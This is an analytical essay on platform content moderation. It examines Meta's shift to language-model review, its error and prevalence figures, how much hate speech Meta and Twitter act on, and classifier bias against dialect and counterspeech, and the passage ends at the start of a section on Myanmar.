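Accounts of that report differ. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the change to 2025, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes 50% as the current share. Hutchinson's headline also presents a share of review tasks as a share of staff. A company could automate 90% of its reviews of one simple kind of content and still need most of its moderators for the rest. The reported figure also excludes posts that older software removed without human review, so it isn't the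 share of all moderation decisions.

People inside Meta told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company had too few measures of the models' performance. They also said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's enormous investments in AI. The change is supposed to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed both the criticism and the motive.

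The Guardian published a harsher account in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays the newspaper's interviews with Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams" with half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees said that the AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that users now found it harder to get such mistakes fixed.

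Some of the losses had other causes. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts across the company, including staff who worked on platform safety, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. APC, a network of civil-society groups, argues that people in poorer and politically fragile countries will suffer most, because online abuse there has led to offline persecution before. Meta had also considered using AI agents to shrink many of its teams by up to 60%, but dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which cites a Reuters investigation. The plan wasn't specific to moderation, but it shows that Meta overestimated what its AI could take over.

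### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

Meta replied to the Guardian that, in its latest tests, the new systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. It had given the Financial Times the same figures five months earlier, in June, so either the systems had not improved since then or Meta was still quoting the earlier tests.

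If a mistake means a wrongful removal, 13% fewer mistakes is a small improvement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, which Meta defines as the share of its removals that are correct, at about 91% on Facebook in mid-2026. If human reviewers had the same record, about 9 of every 100 of their removals would be wrong, and 13% fewer mistakes would lower that to about 8.

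The statement doesn't specify whether missed violations also count as mistakes, who the humans were, which languages they worked in, or who decided which answers were right. If the tests compared the models with hurried contractors, the result is weak evidence of how the models compare with a specialist who speaks the language and has time to read the thread.

The average also hides the results for each policy. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a set of test posts, and a model makes 87 on the same set:

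| | Human mistakes | Model mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 80 | 55 |
| Hate speech | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

In an invented example, a model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 60% more on hate speech. Meta's own results also appear to differ widely between policies. On sexual solicitation, its system found twice as many violations and cut the mistake rate by more than 60%. If the averages of 10% and 13% include sexual solicitation, the results on some other types of content must be below average, and hate speech could be one of them.

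Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose reviewers used to make 100,000 decisions a day and got 10% of them wrong, which is 10,000 mistakes. A model that gets 8.7% wrong has a 13% lower error rate. But if it is so cheap that the company uses it for 500,000 decisions a day, it makes 43,500 mistakes. Employees who deal with complaints would see more than four times as many mistakes, with fewer colleagues to help.

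Meta's figures show no collapse in precision. On Instagram, precision rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% in mid-2026, while the company was introducing the new systems. This is some evidence in Meta's favour, but the figures stop five months before the Guardian's report and combine all policies and languages, so they could easily hide a serious problem with, say, hate speech in Amharic.

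A direct comparison of trained moderators and a language model would help more than any of these figures. Both would judge the same random sample of posts under the same policy, and a panel of specialists would settle the disagreements. There seems to be no public test of this kind for hate speech. Machlovi and colleagues, like most researchers, compared models' judgments with the labels in existing datasets, which other people had produced under different definitions.

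### What the Oversight Board is asking

The Oversight Board (2024), a body of 21 human rights experts that reviews Meta's moderation, had urged platforms to build free expression and human rights into automated tools from the start. Its four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) cautiously welcomed the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They hope that language models will wrongly remove fewer posts, explain decisions better, improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected, and reduce how much of the worst material moderators have to look at.

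The co-chairs' concerns are partly technical. AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may be biased or invent things. The co-chairs also doubt whether safeguards can keep up when a crisis breaks out. Even if the models made no such errors, they would still be concerned that a language model may in effect decide what people can say, without human rights at the centre of its design. They asked Meta to run regular audits based on how the systems actually perform, and to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

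By October, the Oversight Board was preparing guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public for evidence on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers. It also asks when a system should pass a post to a person, how companies should test and audit their systems, and how appeals should work. The Board is asking these basic questions after language models have already taken over half of human review at the largest social media company.

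The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so its report could contain the first informed outside judgement of it. Because the access is confidential, no one else will be able to check that judgement, even though the co-chairs had asked for "maximum transparency".

Some posts are hard to classify. In one of the responses, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A classifier that processes only the text would receive only the number and the emoji. A language model that also processes images has a much better chance of recognizing the antisemitism, since it may have learned both the history and the pun.

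CyberWell points out that people also hide such messages behind jokes and disclaimers, and put them in usernames, comments and audio. A model can only combine these clues if the platform supplies them all, and every addition to the prompt raises the cost. CyberWell also complains that platforms are inconsistent with popular accounts that repeatedly spread hate. A model could apply the same rule to all of them, provided the company doesn't exempt its biggest accounts from the model's review.

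### What is left for people to decide

When a language model makes the decision, posts no longer wait for a human reviewer. The model judges the loan post within seconds, when it might otherwise have sat unread in Meta's queue indefinitely. Moderators no longer have to read every post the company wants judged. This helps the people who would have had to read the worst posts, and it means that posts nobody would have reached get a decision. People still make the other decisions, but at points in the process where they are harder to see.

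When a language model makes the decision, some of the judgments that reviewers used to make have to be written into the policy. If a rule is vague, human reviewers can ask a specialist or remember how their team handled a similar case. A model gives whatever answer its training makes most likely. If Meta wants a consistent answer on "someone who can be deported", its policy writers have to put one in the prompt.

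Policy writers also take over part of the engineers' job. Adding the sentence "If in doubt, leave the post up" works much like raising the removal threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, except that nobody knows how large the effect is until they test the new wording on labelled posts. Palla and colleagues see a risk that companies will start to write rules that models follow easily instead of the rules they want. A ban on listed slurs is easier to test than a ban on dehumanising people, but it would miss dehumanising posts that contain no listed slur, such as the juice box example.

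The audit sample becomes much more important because routine human review no longer reveals the model's mistakes. Wrongful removals are fairly easy to measure. If specialists check 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find 91% correct, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Missed hate speech is harder to measure because it is rare. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about 29 hateful ones. If the model catches 80% of those, its true recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 95%.

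Narrowing that margin to five points either way would take about 85,000 labeled posts in each language. At the earlier rate of $200 per thousand, having each post read once would cost $17,000 per language, which is very little for a large platform. The platform would need fewer labels if it sampled risky or widely viewed posts more often and corrected for this in the calculation.

A platform may also want a language model to label the audit sample. If that model makes the same mistakes as the reviewer, both will pass the juice box video, and the audit will record no mistake. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI was helping it measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the drop to language models closing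 gaps in enforcement.

That may well be right, but the figure can move by as much when Meta changes how it labels its samples. In late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. An audit needs at least some labels from people who haven't seen the model's answer.

Appeals have to change as well. A second human reviewer may disagree with the first, but a model given the same post and policy will usually make the same decision again. An appeal is useful only if it adds something new, such as the author's explanation, the rest of the conversation, a different model or a person. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. It says users can still appeal when it removes a post, but doesn't say whether a person or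 a model will decide.

Meta reportedly trained its models partly on human decisions in appeals. If models decide most appeals, the company will have fewer new human decisions to train the next version on. Those decisions would be a skewed sample even if there were plenty of them. People appeal when their posts are removed, so appeals provide far more evidence of wrongful removals than of hate speech that a model has approved.

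## How much hate speech is acted on?

Large platforms seem to remove only a small minority of hateful posts. Facebook's researchers estimated in 2021 that the company might be acting on as little as 3 to 5% of them. On Twitter, about 20% of hateful tweets had disappeared five months after posting, and users may have deleted many of those themselves. Facebook also said publicly in 2021 that its software found more than 95% of the hate speech the company removed. Both Facebook figures can be true, because the first is a share of all hate speech on the platform and the second is a share of only what was removed.

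### Three measures of the same thousand posts

Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts on a platform, which removes 50 of them within minutes. Its software finds 47 or 48 of those 50 before any user reports them. The other 950 stay up and get 20 views each, so hateful posts account for 19,000 of the 19 million views of all posts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 47.5 of 50 removed posts | 95% |
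| Share of hateful posts removed | 50 of 1,000 hateful posts | 5% |
| Prevalence | 19,000 of 19,000,000 views | 0.1% |

The proactive rate can rise while a platform removes less. If software finds 80 of the posts a platform removes and users report the other 20, the rate is 80%. If the platform then removes only 5 of the 20 that users report, the rate rises to 94%, although 15 more hateful posts stay up. Something like this may have happened at Facebook. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot, in about 2019 the company cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal concluded that this made the software look more successful than it was.

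Prevalence can fall sharply even if a platform removes few posts, because a few posts get most of the views. If the 50 removed posts would have had 1,000 views each, removing them prevented 50,000 of 69,000 hateful views, or 72%. Demotion lowers prevalence without removing anything. But prevalence also falls when a platform narrows its definition of hate speech, or when people spend more time viewing harmless posts.

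The share of hateful posts removed is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires an estimate of how much hate stayed up. For hateful conduct, Meta publishes the prevalence, the number of posts it acted on, the proactive rate, and the numbers of appeals and restored posts. These figures alone aren't enough to calculate the share removed, because prevalence counts views and the others count posts. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane suspects that platforms keep their own estimates private because nobody forces them to publish, and probably also because the numbers are bad.

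### What Facebook said in public and in private

In November 2020, Facebook announced that it had acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter, and that its software had found about 95% of them before users reported them. It also reported the prevalence of hate speech, meaning the share of views on the site that contained it, as 10 or 11 in every 10,000. Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020) instead explained prevalence as a comparison between what the company misses and what it removes.

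Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a stronger claim to Congress in March 2021, that an AI rather than a person did more than 95% of the company's hate speech removals. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, takes this to mean that software both judged the posts and took them down. The proactive rate shows only that software found the posts first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports Zuckerberg's 2020 testimony differently, as a claim that Facebook removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. Neither figure accounts for undetected hate speech.

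Frances Haugen, a data scientist, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving Facebook in May 2021. Her lawyers used them in complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator that polices what companies tell investors. In one internal study quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, researchers estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech, and thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10 to 20% without a major change in strategy. Another document quoted there gives the share deleted as less than 5%, a figure it describes as optimistic. In a 2021 study quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, researchers estimated that Facebook acted on 3 to 5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of violence and incitement, "despite being the best in the world at it".

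Facebook took 22.1 million actions against hate speech in three months of late 2020. If it was also acting on 5% of hate speech then, there were about 440 million hateful posts in that period, and about 420 million of them stayed up.

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied that critics were looking at the wrong number. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) bases the company's defence on the prevalence of hate speech, which had fallen to about 0.05% of views. Rosen argued that removal was only one way to reduce prevalence. Facebook also demoted posts that might be hateful and stopped recommending groups that often shared them. It kept its threshold for automatic removal high because a lower one would also remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. Rosen agreed that the proactive rate doesn't measure what the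 company misses, but he gave no alternative estimate of the share removed.

Much of this is reasonable. A hateful post that nobody sees does little harm, and a platform with imprecise software has good reason to demote a post it isn't sure about. But a tiny percentage of Facebook's views is a large number. When prevalence was about 0.1%, the ADL calculated that people could be seeing hate speech up to 10 billion times a week (Fortune, 2020). Facebook objected that such totals don't describe the average user's experience, but prevalence has the same weakness. At 0.05%, someone who looks at 200 posts a day sees a hateful one every ten days on average, but some people will see none for months and others will see several a day.

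The Journal also quoted a mid-2019 note by a senior Facebook engineer, which is harder to reconcile with Rosen's argument because it is also about views. The engineer estimated that the posts removed by the company's automated systems had generated just 2% of the views of hate speech. That figure can understate the systems' effect, because a post removed after five seconds has generated almost no views, so faster removal would make the percentage smaller. The note also predates the fall in prevalence that Rosen was describing.

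In November, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) reported a fourth consecutive quarterly decline in the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook. Rosen attributed the decline to better technology and changes to the News Feed, and announced that the accounting firm EY would audit the company's figures. Such an audit can check whether Facebook measured prevalence correctly under its own definition of hate speech, but not whether the definition was a good one.

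### Five months on Twitter

Researchers could check Twitter more directly because it gave them wide access to its data at the time. In February 2023, Tonneau and colleagues looked up the tweets they had sampled from a single day the previous September. Of the hateful ones, 20.4% were gone, including 8.6% whose accounts Twitter had suspended. Either Twitter or the author had deleted the rest, and the data don't show which.

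Twitter therefore removed at most about a fifth of the hateful tweets in the sample. Enforcement for hate speech could have been below 8.6%, since Twitter also suspended accounts for spam and other offences.

People delete harmless tweets too, so comparing hateful tweets with the rest gives a better estimate of how many moderation removed. Across the eight languages, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone than non-hateful ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 5.6. If moderation explains the whole difference, Twitter removed about 3 in every 100 hateful tweets for being hateful, and nearly 18 more would have disappeared anyway. Twitter could have removed more than that if people who post hate are less likely than others to delete their own tweets.

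In experimental work, Rafael Jiménez-Durán (2023) estimated that 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 had been removed after one month. Tonneau and colleagues found no other earlier estimate for Twitter. His estimate is close to both the 2.6 points and Facebook's internal estimates, but this is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and don't measure quite the same thing.

Twitter was much better at removing some other kinds of content. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Neither violent nor non-violent hate disappeared at a detectably different rate from neutral tweets.

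So Twitter could remove unwanted content in bulk, although hate speech may have been harder to remove than scams. Scammers often run many similar accounts, which a platform can catch by their behavior without understanding what they write. Unclear labels are a less likely explanation, because the annotators' agreement averaged 0.25 for scams, compared with 0.47 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral.

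Twitter also did not seem to focus on the worst cases. Violent hateful tweets were 1.8 percentage points less likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and several tweets that openly called for mass violence against protected groups were still online. Hateful tweets that drew more attention in their first ten minutes were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

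Twitter could have limited the damage by demoting violent tweets, but the researchers found no sign that it did, since these tweets got no less early engagement than other comparable tweets. This is weak evidence, because the engagement data stop after ten minutes and Twitter may have demoted some tweets later.

The finding about severity is also uncertain because violent hate is rare. At the reported prevalence, the random samples in eight languages would contain only about 60 violent tweets. With a removal rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so Twitter could have given violent tweets some priority without it showing up in the study.

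Two other limits matter less. The researchers collected tweets about ten minutes after posting, so they would have missed any that Twitter removed sooner. But when they searched the collection for severe hate using keywords, they found explicit violations still online. Twitter also changed owners in October 2022, during the five-month period. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the results to the old moderation team, which stayed for about a month and didn't promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. Excluding accounts that the new owner reinstated didn't change the estimates. The old team might still have reached some of the other tweets if it had stayed longer.

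These results can be consistent with Twitter's transparency report for the second half of 2021, which listed hate speech among the categories Twitter acted on most. The study estimates that users posted 225,000 hateful original tweets a day in eight languages, or about 41 million in half a year. Removing 3% of those would take more than 1.2 million actions, a number that would seem high in a report that didn't give the total number of hateful tweets. A typical user with a chronological feed would see one hateful tweet about every two days and a violent one every three weeks.

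### Meta stops searching for most hate speech

In January 2025, Meta decided to reserve proactive enforcement mainly for severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. For less severe violations, including much hateful conduct, it would wait for a user's report. Meta also announced higher thresholds for removal and lifted some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Zuckerberg said at the time that "we're going to catch less bad stuff", but that fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts, according to Information Age.

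The numbers came up in July 2026 at an Australian royal commission, a public inquiry into antisemitism and social cohesion.

| Hateful content Meta acted on | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 5.8 million | 7.4 million |
| July to September 2025 | 1.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Change | −79% | −73% |

Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hate speech early in 2025, its lowest count since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

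When the commissioner asked for a plausible explanation of the 79% drop, Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, replied, "I truly don't know". But Zuckerberg had predicted a drop, and each part of the new approach would contribute to one. Narrower rules mean fewer violations, less searching means Meta finds fewer of them, and higher thresholds mean it removes fewer of those it finds. The totals don't show how much each change contributed.

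User reports may have replaced some of the automated searching that Meta cut, or Meta may never have stopped searching completely. If software was still finding 95% of removed hate speech first in late 2024, user reports accounted for only about 0.3 million of Facebook's 5.8 million actions. By the following summer, total actions had fallen to 1.2 million, still more than the 0.3 million that had come from user reports. Some of the additional posts may be ones that software would previously have removed before anyone could report them.

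Meta presents the change as a success in reducing mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the fall in US enforcement mistakes at more than 75% since the effort began. That fall alone doesn't show that Meta's decisions got better, because a company that removes 79% fewer posts will make about 79% fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement hasn't improved. The comparison is rough, since the 75% covers all of Meta's policies in one country and the 79% covers hateful conduct on Facebook worldwide.

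Another of Meta's figures is even less informative. Meta estimated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Even if the total was only 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed nearly 200 million pieces and still been under 0.1%. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

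Precision would be a better measure of the trade-off Meta made, but the company only began publishing it in late 2025, and as a single figure for all its policies. The effect on hate speech depends on how precise Meta's removals were before the change. The table below shows three possibilities for Facebook, comparing the last quarter of 2024 with the third quarter of 2025. It assumes that 91% of the later actions were correct, which is Facebook's overall figure for mid-2026.

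| Assumed precision in late 2024 | Wrongful actions avoided per quarter | Correct actions lost per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 million | 1.8 million |
| 80% | 1.1 million | 3.5 million |
| 91% | 0.4 million | 4.2 million |

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as leaving a hateful post up, as in the earlier example, the change did more good than harm only if less than about 82% of the old removals were correct. If the two mistakes are equally bad, that share would have to be below about 58%. Meta may know the real figure but hasn't published it.

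### Fewer removals, same prevalence

Meta's strongest defence is that people don't seem to be seeing more hate. A spokesperson said its prevalence was stable throughout 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Good told the royal commission that roughly 0.02% of content is hateful conduct, as Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* reports. Meta's latest figures, which run to June 2026, show steady prevalence in most areas. The exceptions were on Facebook, where nudity fell and violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% to 0.20%, a rise Meta attributes to real-world events.

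Meta acted on 10 million fewer hateful posts a quarter without any visible effect on prevalence, perhaps because many of those posts were harmless or few people would have seen them. Some of the posts no longer count as hateful under the new rules, so they can't add to prevalence however many people see them.

But even if all 10 million were hateful, the effect might be too small to notice. They would make up 0.005% of 200 billion pieces of content. If they got an average number of views, prevalence would rise from 0.02% to 0.025%. That would be a quarter more hate speech, but Meta rounds its estimates to the nearest hundredth of a percent, which could easily hide the increase.

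The same figures give a very rough estimate of how much hateful content Meta acts on now. If 0.02% of 200 billion pieces of content were hateful and stayed up, that would be 40 million pieces. Meta acted on 3.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, or about 7% of the combined total. With 500 billion pieces of content, the share would be about 3%. This estimate assumes that hateful posts get as many views as other posts and that all of Meta's actions were correct, so it could be well off. Still, it suggests that the leaked estimates from 2021 are not obviously out of date.

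A stable average can also hide large changes in particular places. In June 2026, a watchdog group reported a sharp rise in violent threats against US lawmakers on Facebook since the rollback, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Ynetnews reports a fourfold increase in threats and hate speech. Meta questioned the group's conclusions and pointed to its prevalence figures. The group's findings and Meta's figures could both be right, since comments aimed at politicians are a tiny fraction of what people see on Facebook. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effects of weaker moderation from those of angrier politics.

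Meta doesn't track hateful conduct by target, so it can't say whether particular groups are now facing more abuse, according to *Platforms can’t measure antisemitism* in The Australian Jewish News. If attacks on Jews doubled while attacks on other groups declined, Meta's total for hateful conduct might not change.

### When a report leads nowhere

Good told the commission that waiting for reports makes Meta less likely to remove harmless posts. He accepted that some violating posts may stay up because nobody reports them, and said the company was monitoring this carefully. Even when someone reports a post, Meta may not have a person review it.

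In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video, probably AI-generated, that appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. She had said no such thing. The councillor and another person reported the video for bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems didn't give it enough priority for human review, so it stayed up. Both appealed, and again nobody at Meta reviewed it. The video and the photo album it belonged to received more than 5,000 views.

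A person at Meta reviewed the video only after one of the two took the case to the Oversight Board. The company then decided that the video broke no rule. In September 2026, ten months after the video appeared, the Board overturned that decision in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. The majority found that the video accused refugees as a whole of serious sexual crimes, which Meta's hateful-conduct policy prohibits. Meta had argued that the video referred only to some refugees. A minority of the Board also thought the video wasn't hate speech, because it targeted the politician's supposed views.

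The two people had reported the video under a different policy from the one the majority applied. The Board found no violation of the bullying rules, which give public figures less protection. A person who sees something hateful may not know which rule it breaks, so a system that relies on reports needs to check for violations other than the one the user selected.

The ADL tried to measure how often reports fail by reporting 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram through the ordinary reporting tool in January and February 2026. Instagram removed 7% of the 253 items, according to Israel National News. The ADL chose the items and judged that they broke Instagram's rules, and it published the results ahead of a Meta shareholder vote, so 7% isn't a reliable estimate for all reports. But the ADL specialises in recognising extremist material, so an ordinary user who reports the loan post has little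 reason to expect a better result.

### Technology, money and choice

Much hate speech is never acted on partly because of the limits of the technology. In a 2019 note, a Facebook engineer wrote that the company "possibly never will have a model" that catches even most of the harmful content on its site. That forecast seems less likely to hold now that platforms use large language models, but it fairly described the classifiers of the time.

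Some of the failures in the leaked documents had more to do with money. Facebook could have paid people to build classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, but it had none, so its systems never flagged much of the anti-Muslim content in those languages, including posts that compared Muslims to pigs and dogs. The company also cut the time reviewers spent on user complaints, even though it knew that its software missed most hate speech. The cost estimates for Twitter suggest that platforms can afford far more human review in at least some languages.

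Other failures were deliberate exceptions. Under a programme called XCheck, Facebook shielded certain high-profile users from most enforcement in 2020. Facebook said the programme was meant to add a second check where its rules were hard to apply, but an internal report quoted by CBS News found that the company reviewed less than 10% of the content covered.

The 2025 change is the clearest evidence that policy affects how much hate speech is acted on. The 79% drop in nine months happened because Meta chose to search less, remove less and allow more, not because its technology got worse. Meta made that choice partly because its software was making mistakes. Good told the royal commission that after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Jewish users had lost posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism. A more precise classifier would have let Meta keep searching with fewer such mistakes.

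How much each factor matters depends on the post. The researchers found open calls for mass violence on Twitter with a keyword search, so Twitter could have found them too, and the limits of detection technology are a poor excuse for leaving them up for five months. Coded attacks in languages without good classifiers need better software or many more reviewers. Neither would have been enough to remove the video of the Scottish councillor, because Meta eventually examined it under the Oversight Board's scrutiny and still decided to leave it up.

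## What harm comes from removing too much and too little?

Platforms do harm when they remove a harmless post, which silences its author, and when they leave up a hateful one, which exposes other people to it. The evidence on these errors is of different kinds. Tests of classifiers show how often software would flag harmless posts, while users' testimony and company reviews show what platforms removed or left up. Only a few studies follow people afterwards to find out how the error affected them, and most of those concern people who saw hateful posts.

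### Dialect and false flags

In 2019, two teams of researchers warned that hate speech datasets were training classifiers to penalise the way many Black Americans write. Some words that are insults elsewhere can be casual or friendly in African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on millions of other tweets, which a language model had sorted by whether the writer's vocabulary was typical of Black or white neighbourhoods in the United States.

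The widest gap came from the classifier trained on the dataset behind *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, which Davidson had helped to build. It labelled 4.9% of the Black-associated tweets as hate speech, compared with 1.9% of the white-associated ones. For offensive language, the figures were 17.3% and 6.5%. Classifiers trained on the other datasets also applied most of their negative labels more often to Black-associated tweets, at 1.1 to 2.2 times the rate for white-associated ones. One classifier applied its "racism" label more often to white-associated tweets, but it hardly ever used that label.

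Nobody had labelled the test tweets, so the study doesn't show how many of the flags were wrong. Part of the gap may come from particular words, such as a sexist insult that appeared in 1.7% of the Black-associated tweets and 0.5% of the white-associated ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word, the gap usually shrank but didn't disappear.

Maarten Sap and colleagues, also in 2019, traced the bias to the labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African-American English offensive when the researchers first pointed out its dialect. Models trained on the usual labels marked such tweets as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

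Later work looked for causes and remedies. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) sorted the tweets in a large dataset by topic and found that some topics were strongly associated with race and especially likely to be labeled abusive. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic text while making it harder for a second model to guess the dialect from the classifier's internal representation of the text. This substantially reduced false flags on African-American English, with minimal loss in hate speech detection.

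All of this work measures errors by annotators and classifiers, and doesn't show that a platform removed any of the tweets. The classifiers that Davidson and colleagues trained relied on words and short phrases, but platforms now use far more capable models. Those models may still have the problem. In the comparison of seven moderation systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave high hate scores to compliments that contained slurs against Black people.

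### People who quote hate or describe it

Quotation caused some of the false flags on Twitter, and it is common in replies to hateful comments. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A person who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the words to attack Jews, while a person who replies that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes only mentions the words. Such replies are called counterspeech.

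In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. They used pairs of hateful statements and replies written by experts.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective API (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
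| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The margins of error are mostly between five and ten percentage points, so the ranking of systems with similar scores is uncertain. GPT-4 did best, but its errors could still matter on a notorious post. Suppose 100 hateful comments each draw ten counterspeech replies that quote them. GPT-4 would flag 80 of the hateful comments and 89 of the 1,000 replies, so deleting everything it flagged would remove more counterspeech than hate.

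Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. On hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread this way, compared with 4.5% of the others. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors, so a platform that uses a language model could prevent some of them by rewriting its prompt. Ordinary users' posts may be harder to classify than experts' posts because ordinary users often leave out quotation marks.

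These are again classifier errors on test material. A related problem is that people who describe experiencing racism often have to describe something offensive, and the evidence for this is better because it comes from real posts. On a neighbourhood social network, five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism, and so did other users.

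In a later experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post suppressed came away with a worse view of the community and of their own place in it. The experiment can support a causal claim about these attitudes, but it did not measure behavior, such as whether people left the site. A reworded set of guidelines made users across the political spectrum less likely to silence these posts.

A platform can't solve this problem just by switching off its classifier, because users also flag posts. Since 2025, Meta has relied more on user reports to find less severe violations. If users are quick to report people who talk about racism, some of the bias will still reach the review queue.

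### Who says their posts disappear

Researchers outside the platforms rarely see removal records, so Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed users instead for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). Of the 909 adults they surveyed in the United States, 29% said a social media site had taken down their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with, and 12% said this had happened to their account.

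| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender (not transgender) | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black participants were also more likely than white participants to report losing an account (16% compared with 10%), but the difference in reported content removals was not statistically significant.

Similar removal rates may reflect different kinds of decision. In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people from these groups which posts they had lost. Conservatives more often described offensive posts, misinformation or hate speech removed under the sites' rules. Transgender participants described posts about being transgender and posts that sites had treated as adult content even though they followed the guidelines. Black participants often described posts about racism or racial justice.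 The researchers concluded that sites were right to remove many of the conservatives' posts, while the other two groups more often lost posts that were allowed or fell into a grey area.

That conclusion depends on participants' descriptions, since the researchers couldn't see the posts. The researchers also disclose that they are all politically liberal, which is relevant when judging whether a conservative's post was offensive. The survey covers reported removals of every kind, including nudity and misinformation, so its percentages aren't rates of wrongful removal for hate speech. Unlike classifier tests, it includes people's reports that a platform acted on their posts.

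### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The most serious allegations about hate speech that stayed up come from countries with mass violence. Starting in August 2017, Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. In 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar, where for most users Facebook was the internet. It called the company's response slow and ineffective. A consultancy hired by Facebook reached similar conclusions later that year, and Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its site to incite violence.

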